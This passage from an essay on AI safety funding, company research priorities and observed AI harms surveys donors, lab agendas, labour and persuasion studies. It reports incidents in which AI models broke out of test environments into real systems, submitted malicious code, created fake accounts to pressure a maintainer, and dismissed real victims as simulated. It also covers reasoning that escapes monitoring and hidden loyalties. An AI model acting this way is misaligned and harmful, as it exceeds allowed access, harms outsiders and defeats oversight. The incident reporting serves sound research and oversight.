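The field may soon have far more money, most of it from the companies whose products safety researchers study. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven cofounders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company has also committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares*). Those shares would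 be worth about $75 billion at the listing price. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this projection depends on both companies completing their listings. Most of the money will probably go to other causes, but if AI safety received 5%, it would get $2 billion a year, more than all the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026.

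The new donors may not share the Ford Foundation's priorities. Many of Anthropic's founders and employees have close ties to effective altruism, which favors causes such as AI safety and global health, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). This suggests that work on AI takeover will receive more of their money than work on biased hiring, and that work on malaria could receive more than either. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so it will take time to find out.

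Donors with shares in an AI company have a conflict of interest. Suppose a donor owns $100 million of Anthropic stock and has to choose between two grants. One would fund a technique that makes models follow instructions more reliably, which might raise the value of the stock. The other would fund a campaign to break up the largest AI companies, which might lower it. Even a sincere donor could find the arguments for the first grant more convincing because of the stock.

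This bias could affect how money is divided between the two dangers, because in some research on power concentration the danger is the AI company itself, as in Hadshar's story about Apex. A donor who owns shares in such a company might be more willing to fund work on stopping a president from misusing AI than research into whether AI companies have too much power over presidents.

Researchers who investigate the companies can also come to depend on those companies' success. Coefficient supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate. Stan worries that if such groups come to rely on fortunes made from AI stocks, independent scrutiny of the companies will rise and fall with their share prices.

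Some funders have safeguards against conflicts of interest. In October 2026 Coefficient said that it and Good Ventures, the foundation of its main donors, by default donate all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither funder has a financial reason to oppose a policy that would hurt those companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, but its planned $100 million is only about 5% of the 2026 total.

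Donors can also act against their financial interests. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could make AI companies less valuable. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. If he is right, Tallinn is paying for campaigns that could make him poorer. This is a good reason not to assume that donors' investments determine their grants, though we can't predict from one unusual donor what thousands of newly rich employees will do.

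The dependence on share prices is a problem even if every donor is impartial. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to the field if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter said that Claude put the chance of this at 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher. After such a fall, the Anthropic founders' pledge would be worth about $22 billion instead of $112 billion. That is still 12 times the field's expected giving for 2026, but a charity that had hired staff expecting the larger sum would be in trouble.

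Another comment on Chen's questions was that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI progress slowed. This is plausible for takeover, since a slowdown would give researchers more time. It is less plausible for misuse and surveillance, because criminals and governments would keep the models they already had, and the people trying to protect others from them would have less money.

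## AI companies: what they say they prioritize and what they publish

AI companies also decide which safety research gets done, because they have the most advanced models, the records of how people use them, and the computing power for large experiments. Their public plans are most specific about outsiders who misuse AI and about AI that escapes control. The plans are vaguer about lost jobs, and vaguer still about people who gain power through AI, including the companies' own leaders.

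### Google DeepMind's four classes of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains which risks Google DeepMind works on and why. It considers only harms large enough to damage humanity significantly, and sorts them into four classes, partly by who, if anyone, intends them.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure |
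| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend | The AI gives its overseers a convincing answer that it knows is wrong |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realizing it | An AI that runs a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | Competing companies all cut their safety testing |

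Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment. They want to prevent misuse by testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, if it does, keeping bad actors from using those capabilities. They propose to address misalignment by training the model well and, in case that fails, restricting its access and monitoring it like an untrustworthy employee.

Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should make severe accidents much less likely. It leaves out structural risks because there are many of them, each may need its own solution, and an AI company can do little about them, since they often call for new norms or institutions. Co-author Allan Dafoe had urged analysts to take structural risks seriously in a 2019 article with Remco Zwetsloot, so the company knew what it was leaving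 out.

Timing probably also shaped the plan, since Shah and colleagues thought powerful AI might plausibly arrive by 2030. They preferred safeguards that developers could quickly add to existing training methods, which would exclude a new treaty organization. The plan doesn't cover the most extreme takeover scenarios, because it leaves any new risks from superintelligence to later research.

Shah and colleagues add that much of their technical work will still help with structural risks. If researchers can train a model toward any target, a government can require models to meet a standard that is too vague to write as code, such as "don't manipulate voters". This would be a benefit, but the president in the opening example also needs the ability to train a model toward any target.

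The definitions also leave a gap. Misuse and misalignment both involve harm that the developer didn't intend, so neither includes a company's own leaders using its AI to seize power. Such a coup wouldn't count as a structural risk either if one leader could have prevented it by changing their mind. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four classes don't cover everything, but a plan that addresses only misuse and misalignment doesn't cover this kind of coup. Some of their safeguards would still help. For example, they want to limit how many people can access a model's weights alone, which would hinder both a thief and an engineer who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty.

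### Anthropic's teams and agenda

Anthropic splits the work among several teams. Its *Alignment* page describes a team that trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless and tests whether it stays that way. Its *Frontier Red Team* page describes another that stress-tests models to find out what they can do and studies the implications for cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Its *Societal Impacts* page describes a third that studies how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another. Nearly 81,000 people took part in a study of what users want and fear from AI.

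In May 2026 Anthropic published an agenda for the Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on the world using information that only a leading AI company has (Anthropic, 2026). The agenda covers economic effects, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and AI's role in research, including research on AI itself. Several of its questions would suit a study of gradual disempowerment. The institute asks how anyone will become an expert if AI does the junior jobs in which people used to learn, whether workers can keep their influence, and what happens to a society's beliefs when much of the population consults the same few models. It also asks whether AI companies and governments could adjust how fast AI spreads through each industry, much as central banks use interest rates to moderate inflation.

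The agenda has no separate heading for power concentration, but it touches on the subject in questions about surveillance and repression, and about whether governments or companies should be able to slow an explosion in AI capabilities. None of the questions is about what would stop a company like Anthropic from using AI to gain power that nobody could check. Anthropic addresses that danger in Claude's constitution, which instructs Claude to refuse such requests even from Anthropic, but setting a rule is different from researching whether Claude would follow it.

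A research agenda is also a much weaker commitment than a goal with a deadline. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page, the company promised in February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be ready by January 1, 2027, and at least match the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to look for jailbreaks. The company reported success in October. It would be hard to set a similar goal for "sharing the gains" from AI, because nobody has a test that shows when a society has done it. Companies may therefore make faster progress on misuse even if their leaders care just as much about inequality.

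### What Amodei proposes, and what Anthropic did

Anthropic's chief executive sets out a plan for US legislation in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It has five parts:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to test the models and submit to audits.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access much like an employee's.
- Speed limits would prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.
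- The industry would slow the development of the most advanced AI.

Amodei cites cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control to show that developers' choices matter. He also opposes stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His worry about this kind of power concentration therefore limits how far he would slow down. None of the five parts of his proposal deals with wages or who should own the profits, though it proposes a single safety law and isn't a full list of his concerns.

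Anthropic has also taken some of these steps voluntarily. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and secure its weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Better alignment mainly defends against loss of control, while better security also helps prevent harms from obedient AI, since a stolen model could obey the thief.

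A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed to a passage in the essay that describes moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, so Anthropic didn't have to take them from the team that studies AI's effects on society.

### OpenAI

Some of OpenAI's work on the effects of AI happens outside the company, through grants from the OpenAI Foundation, so a count of papers by OpenAI's own researchers would not include it.

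Barak's proposals for keeping government AI under the law also come from inside OpenAI, but he made them in personal essays, which don't commit the company to spend anything on the problem.

### Shorter horizons for interpretability

Interpretability researchers long worked patiently toward a complete explanation of how neural networks function. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from that aim. The team now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research on how models think.

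Lindsey's reasons come from recent experience with misaligned models. Researchers often catch bad behavior by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team therefore wants to monitor what happens inside the model. It also investigates incidents, such as Claude's attacks on real computer systems, where it is often important to find out what the model was "thinking".

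Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and several co-authors, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems the team could help solve directly, with solutions it could test.

Critics of takeover research often ask for more attention to present problems. Both teams have moved in that direction, but the problems they chose mostly involve misaligned models, and their work has not shifted toward harms from obedient AI, such as biased hiring or surveillance.

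### What the companies publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into the category that fit it best.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 |
| Explaining a model's internal mechanisms | 19 |
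| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models for experiments | 1 |
| Safety when AI systems interact | 0 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The first two subjects account for 50 of the 80 papers. None of the papers fell under interacting AI systems, which is relevant to structural harm because such harm often arises from interactions. Google DeepMind had published papers on these interactions, but they weren't specifically about safety. We can't tell from the count whether the companies neglected harm to society in general, because Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out research on reducing risks from AI already in use and on the social settings in which AI operates.

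The table is also out of date. By April 2025, Shah and colleagues had made control of misaligned models one of Google DeepMind's two defenses against misalignment. Anthropic has since published a post on problems that arise when AI agents work together. Delaney and colleagues had warned that research on interacting systems might progress slowly without outside funding, and one post doesn't prove them wrong. But a funder who relied on the table's 2024 zeros today could pay for work that a company is already doing.

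Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) took a larger sample in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* and included work on AI that people were already using. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities, and sorted them into eight categories.

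By this count, companies devote a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities do, roughly one in six against one in eight. But Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly happen before a product's release. Attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined, and by the end of the period only universities were still studying ethics and bias.

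They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and effects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of these.

The companies' research choices matter outside the companies because other researchers cite their work so often. After dividing the credit for joint papers, Strauss and colleagues counted 119,845 citations to 1,527 company papers on generative AI and 78,858 citations to 3,578 university papers. Company papers averaged about 78 citations each, and university papers about 22.

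Most of the neglected subjects in this study are limited harms that AI is already causing. The search terms don't cover job loss, coups or mass surveillance, so the study provides good evidence about published research on misinformation but little about research on permanent harm from obedient AI. Its sample also ends before the Anthropic Institute published its agenda. Strauss and colleagues received funding from the Omidyar Network, which supports work on AI's social effects, so they have some stake in finding a gap in that work.

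### What publications leave out

A company can do a great deal of safety work without publishing it. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons a company might not publish. A safety technique may also make a model more capable, so publishing it would help competitors. A paper on defenses against jailbreaks may help people who write jailbreaks. Sometimes researchers don't want the trouble of writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues note that companies also change their models in response to internal testing and user complaints, and much of that work never becomes a paper.

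Even outsiders who see a company's internal evidence can't always share it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to confidential material about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

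It is hard to measure how much of the companies' published work concerns safety. One online analysis used a language model to classify posts and papers on three companies' websites by their titles. It found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, which surprised its author. One reader pointed out that the analysis had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carries many of its safety posts. Another objected that Google DeepMind's safety share looks small because it publishes a lot of ordinary science, while none of the companies publishes most of its work on making language models more capable. Safety's measured share can therefore change when a company moves posts to a separate blog or becomes more secretive, even if its researchers keep doing the same work.

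### Six percent of research computing power

Computing power may be a better measure because a company can't use the same chip for two experiments at once. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes figures on how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose this measure partly because outsiders can check computing power more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

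Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate covers only that week, before the company announced the delay and the staff transfers.

If the figure is typical, safety research uses 6% of Anthropic's research chips and other research uses 94%. Anthropic could double the computing power for safety by moving about 6% of the other research's share. That is a small loss compared with closing one safety program to supply another, so a shortage of chips is a poor reason for a company to make its safety teams compete with one another.

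The figure doesn't show how the 6% divides between misuse and loss of control. It would also be a misleading measure of research on AI's social effects, because most of that research needs little computing power. A company could triple its staff of economists without visibly changing the figure.

### Why companies might prefer alignment

Delaney and colleagues identify three commercial reasons to do safety research: it can protect a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations and make its products more useful. RLHF offers all three benefits. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also makes a chatbot more likely to give customers a helpful answer and less likely to insult them.

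Reputation also helps with hiring, as Amodei acknowledges. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks such competition can make the whole industry safer. It works best for practices that impress recruits, and an engineer choosing between job offers may care more about alignment than about the companies' research on unemployment.

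Research on a product's effects can hurt the company that sells it. If a company publishes a finding that its chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier, the parents' lawyers can quote it in court, a risk the company can avoid by not doing the study. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have financial and reputational reasons to play down such problems. They complain that the companies' occasional reports on harm focus almost entirely on malicious users and ignore profitable uses that may do just as much damage.

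Their own figures suggest that incentives are only part of the explanation. Universities have no chatbot to sell, yet only 6% of their papers dealt with the risky subjects, compared with 4% for the companies. A lack of data may hold universities back, since the companies keep the records of how people use their products. Incentives seem a better explanation for ethics and bias, where universities kept publishing and the companies stopped.

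Anthropic has also published research that a cautious company might have withheld. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. These results are awkward for a company that worries publicly about job losses, and the study is a counterexample to the claim that companies avoid research on jobs. But it is a weak one, because it also found that employees wrote more code and closed more sales as they adopted AI tools, which is what business customers want to hear.

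A harder test would be a study of whether the company itself was becoming too powerful to regulate, because the company could not easily use an unfavorable result as advertising.

Companies also choose what to emphasize with regulators and investors in mind. Anthropic grew out of the fear that AI could end humanity and is now a public company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes its split with the safety movement that helped create it. A statement about safety can reassure a regulator, attract a recruit or worry a shareholder. The statement may still be true, but a company's sacrifices are better evidence of its priorities. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay to improve alignment and security, which Amodei considers substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be informative to see an AI company accept a similar delay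 to protect jobs.

### Whose job is it?

AI companies can reasonably reply to the charge that they neglect structural harm by saying that nobody elected them. A company that designed the tax on its own profits, or the limits on its own power, would have a conflict of interest. Governments, courts and independent researchers have a better claim to do this work. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that dealing with AI's risks would take government action as well as voluntary steps by companies. Many employees have also asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

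But outsiders can't do this work without information. A government that wants to retrain workers needs to know which tasks AI is taking over, and an AI company may see this in its records long before it appears in employment statistics. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers access to data on how AI behaves in use, probably with legal protection from lawsuits over sharing it. Anthropic has released one dataset to help outsiders study how people use Claude. This division of labor seems sensible because the company supplies data that only it has and outsiders draw the conclusions.

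Governments may also be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. AI took four years to go from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Many legislatures would struggle to pass and enforce one complicated law in that time. Companies that leave structural problems to governments are accepting that some will get worse before anyone acts.

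The reply doesn't work at all for dangers that begin inside a company. A legislature can forbid an executive to train a secretly loyal AI, but it can't tell whether the executive has done so unless someone examines the model. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, and Amodei wants the law to require them. The evaluators could look for hidden loyalties if they were allowed to see what the company's own leaders ask the model to do.

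## Harms observed so far and expert estimates of those to come

AI has already done some harm in both ways, and each side of the debate can point to cases that support its view. We can compare them fairly by asking the same questions about each case: what happened, how many people it affected, how sure we are of the cause, and whether anyone can undo the harm.

| | What happened | Who was affected | How sure is the cause? | Can anyone undo it? |
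|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Obedient AI: jobs** | US companies hired fewer white-collar workers than past growth predicts | Perhaps 1.5 million jobs | AI is one of several possible causes | Partly, with retraining |
| **Obedient AI: influence campaigns** | Foreign operators spread AI-written articles and forged documents | An unknown number of readers | They clearly used AI, but its effect on opinion is unclear | Mostly |
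| **Hard to classify: chatbot harms** | States allege that a chatbot encouraged delusions, suicide and violence | Unknown | The courts have yet to decide | Not for anyone who died |
| **Loss of control: Anthropic's tests** | Models entered real computer systems in four incidents | A few organizations | Logs record what the models did | Probably for the most part |
| **Loss of control: a British government test** | Models targeted real people and organizations in 10 test runs | A small number | Logs record what the models did | Yes, since testers found no real-world harm |

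### Jobs that companies never filled

The 1.5 million figure comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. Irwin and Brown report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The jobs are missing because companies didn't hire, not because they laid people off. If AI is responsible, this is a structural harm from obedient AI, because each employer gets what it wants from the software and none of them set out to shrink a whole class of jobs.

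The estimate compares about 31.9 million actual jobs with the 33.4 million there would be if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019, so it is sensitive to the assumed trend. If these jobs would have grown half a percentage point more slowly each year since 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, that would explain about 1.1 million of the 1.5 million missing jobs. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

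US unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, so many of the people who would have taken the missing jobs are presumably doing something else.

Job advertisements provide better evidence that AI plays a part. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. But technology companies both use a lot of AI and suffer when borrowing is expensive, so interest rates could also explain some of the drop.

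In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo compared occupations in which people use Claude heavily with occupations in which they don't, before and after 2023. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the heavily exposed occupations. Low earners had the worst losses, and there was no significant effect on high earners. Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Their data end in 2025, so they can't rule out a later fall in hiring, but their result suggests that counting jobs misses harm to people who kept theirs.

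Some of this harm may be hard to undo for individuals even if the economy recovers. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, forecasts that the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. It also estimates that about 11 million workers may have to change occupations, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

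### Persuasion in experiments and in elections

The findings of two large studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether AI can change what people believe. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The humans included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

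In another of their experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

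In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinion by 21 points.

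Both studies found that a long, focused conversation can change people's minds. Their implications differ because Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have that conversation, whereas the secretly persuasive chatbot could persuade people only when its subject came up. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

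If one company did this to everyone who used its chatbot, even 1 point could decide a close referendum, since among 10 million voters it would be 100,000 people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The chatbot that hid its purpose came closer to manipulation, so its much smaller effect is somewhat reassuring.

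Outside experiments, there is little evidence so far that AI has changed many votes. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterm elections and then did worse than the polls had predicted. They might have done even worse without it, and advertising doesn't involve conversation with voters. Tadepalli's figures for chatbots that text voters are more directly relevant. In one campaign, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more, which amounts to 170 to 340 long conversations per 100,000 voters targeted.

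Among the harms observed so far, foreign influence campaigns are the clearest example of misuse. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation, according to the cybersecurity publication The Record (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists, but their social media comments drew little attention.

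Of the 112 entries in the data behind *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), 58 misrepresented what prominent politicians had said or done, for example by faking a policy announcement. The count doesn't measure how many voters believed any of them, which is much harder to find out.

### Chatbot harms that nobody intended

Eight states sued OpenAI in October, after Florida did in June. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. These cases are harder to classify because many of the alleged harms were intended by neither the company nor the user, though people often cite such cases as present harms from AI that works as intended.

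Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him plan an attack, and it does. This is misuse, because the AI obeyed its user, though probably not its developer. Now suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her neighbors are spying on her, and it agrees with her for weeks until she stops leaving the house. This is a failure of alignment, because she didn't want to become ill and its developer presumably didn't want that either. It isn't loss of control, since the developer can still retrain or withdraw the chatbot.

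But the second case, like YouTube's recommendations, would be a harm from obedient AI if the company had trained the chatbot to keep people talking and knew that some of them would get hurt. Documents released at trial may show which description is right. A court would also have to decide how far the chatbot contributed to each injury. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

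The classification affects what a funder should pay for. Better alignment could protect the woman with the delusion, but it would do nothing about a company that knowingly prioritized its users' attention over their health. A harm that is limited for society can also be permanent for the people it happens to, as the deaths were.

### Break-ins during security tests

The record on loss of control is newer and involves far fewer people. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products.

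Anthropic began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later discovered that this search had missed some tests, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. A search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious. Most of those transcripts gave the model no chance to reach the internet, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate.

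In a separate incident, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so a configuration error can't explain this incident. AISI's October account says no real-world harm resulted.

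None of this amounts to a takeover. The models were pursuing narrow tasks people had given them, and nothing suggests that they were trying to gain lasting power over anyone. The people in charge could also stop them, so the incidents weren't even a complete loss of control. The institute contained its incident about an hour after discovering it. But people can stop a model only if they know it needs stopping, and Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August.

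Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Better security would have prevented the break-ins without correcting either fault.

### Why the record favors frequent harms

By a simple count, obedient AI has caused the great majority of the harm so far. Even if AI caused only a tenth of the missing jobs, that would be 150,000 jobs, while a model has entered the systems of only a handful of organizations. Dividing a research budget in proportion to past harm would leave almost nothing for work on takeover.

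If safety research divided its resources according to the harms observed so far, it would spend almost nothing on preventing an AI takeover or an AI-backed dictatorship, because neither has happened. But a harm has to be fairly common to appear in a short record. Suppose some permanent catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance of avoiding it for four years is 0.98⁴, or about 92%, but the chance that it happens at least once in 30 years is about 45%. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the 30-year figure would be only 3%, yet the first four years would probably look the same.

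This arithmetic assumes that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely while AI keeps getting more capable. Any list of past harms will also include only events that civilization survived, because a catastrophe that ended it would never be recorded.

Minor incidents can still be evidence of the risk of major ones. Before the shuttle *Challenger* exploded, other shuttles had returned safely with damaged booster seals. A count of deaths from failed seals would have been zero, but an engineer inspecting the seals could see they weren't working as designed.

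In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed their own incident in simulation. They found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So a model that answers ethical questions correctly can still act wrongly while carrying out a task. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, so the fault is less likely to be peculiar to one company's training. They advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

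Early evidence can also bear on permanent harm from obedient AI. The fall in entry-level hiring bears on the first step in the gradual disempowerment argument, that AI will replace human work. The lawsuits bear on a later step, that governments will stop serving their citizens, since states that sue one of the richest AI companies are still acting on their citizens' behalf. Neither is much evidence about the risk of a coup. A better warning sign of that would be a model with a hidden loyalty, or an army that replaced soldiers who could refuse an order with obedient AI.

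### What researchers and the public say

Where there is no record of harm to draw on, a funder has to rely partly on judgment. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked about the worst outcomes in three ways and gave different versions to different people.

| Probability that researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
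|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome because humans are unable to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The last answer is odd because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A survey that asked about extinction through misuse in the same detail might also have produced a higher estimate.

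The same researchers also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved, and many were highly concerned about harms from obedient AI. Of those surveyed, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% each for dangerous groups making weapons such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations.

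These answers are consistent with the probabilities in the table, because concern about a scenario can reflect both how likely it is and how bad it would be. A researcher might think that AI will almost certainly spread lies and has a 5% chance of ending humanity, and call both a substantial concern. Adding the "substantial" and "extreme" answers together also hides how strong the concern is. If 90 out of 100 people are substantially worried about deepfakes and 50 are extremely worried about extinction, deepfakes rank first when both answers are counted, but extinction ranks first when only "extreme" answers are.

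The questions about extinction also don't clearly cover a permanent human dictatorship, which might not count as the "disempowerment" of humanity because a human would still be in charge. We therefore can't use the survey to compare how likely researchers think such a dictatorship is with how likely they think an AI takeover is, which is the comparison a funder most needs.

The public worries more than experts about some present harms. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 56% of the public and 25% of the experts were very or extremely concerned about job losses. Concern about inaccurate information was similar, at 66% of the public and 70% of the experts. Americans surveyed by Hoes and Gilardi thought present harms more likely than an existential catastrophe.

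Answers to a broader question may not show this difference at all. An October 2026 AP-NORC poll is titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a view someone could hold because they fear losing their job or because they fear a takeover.

### Forecasts of when

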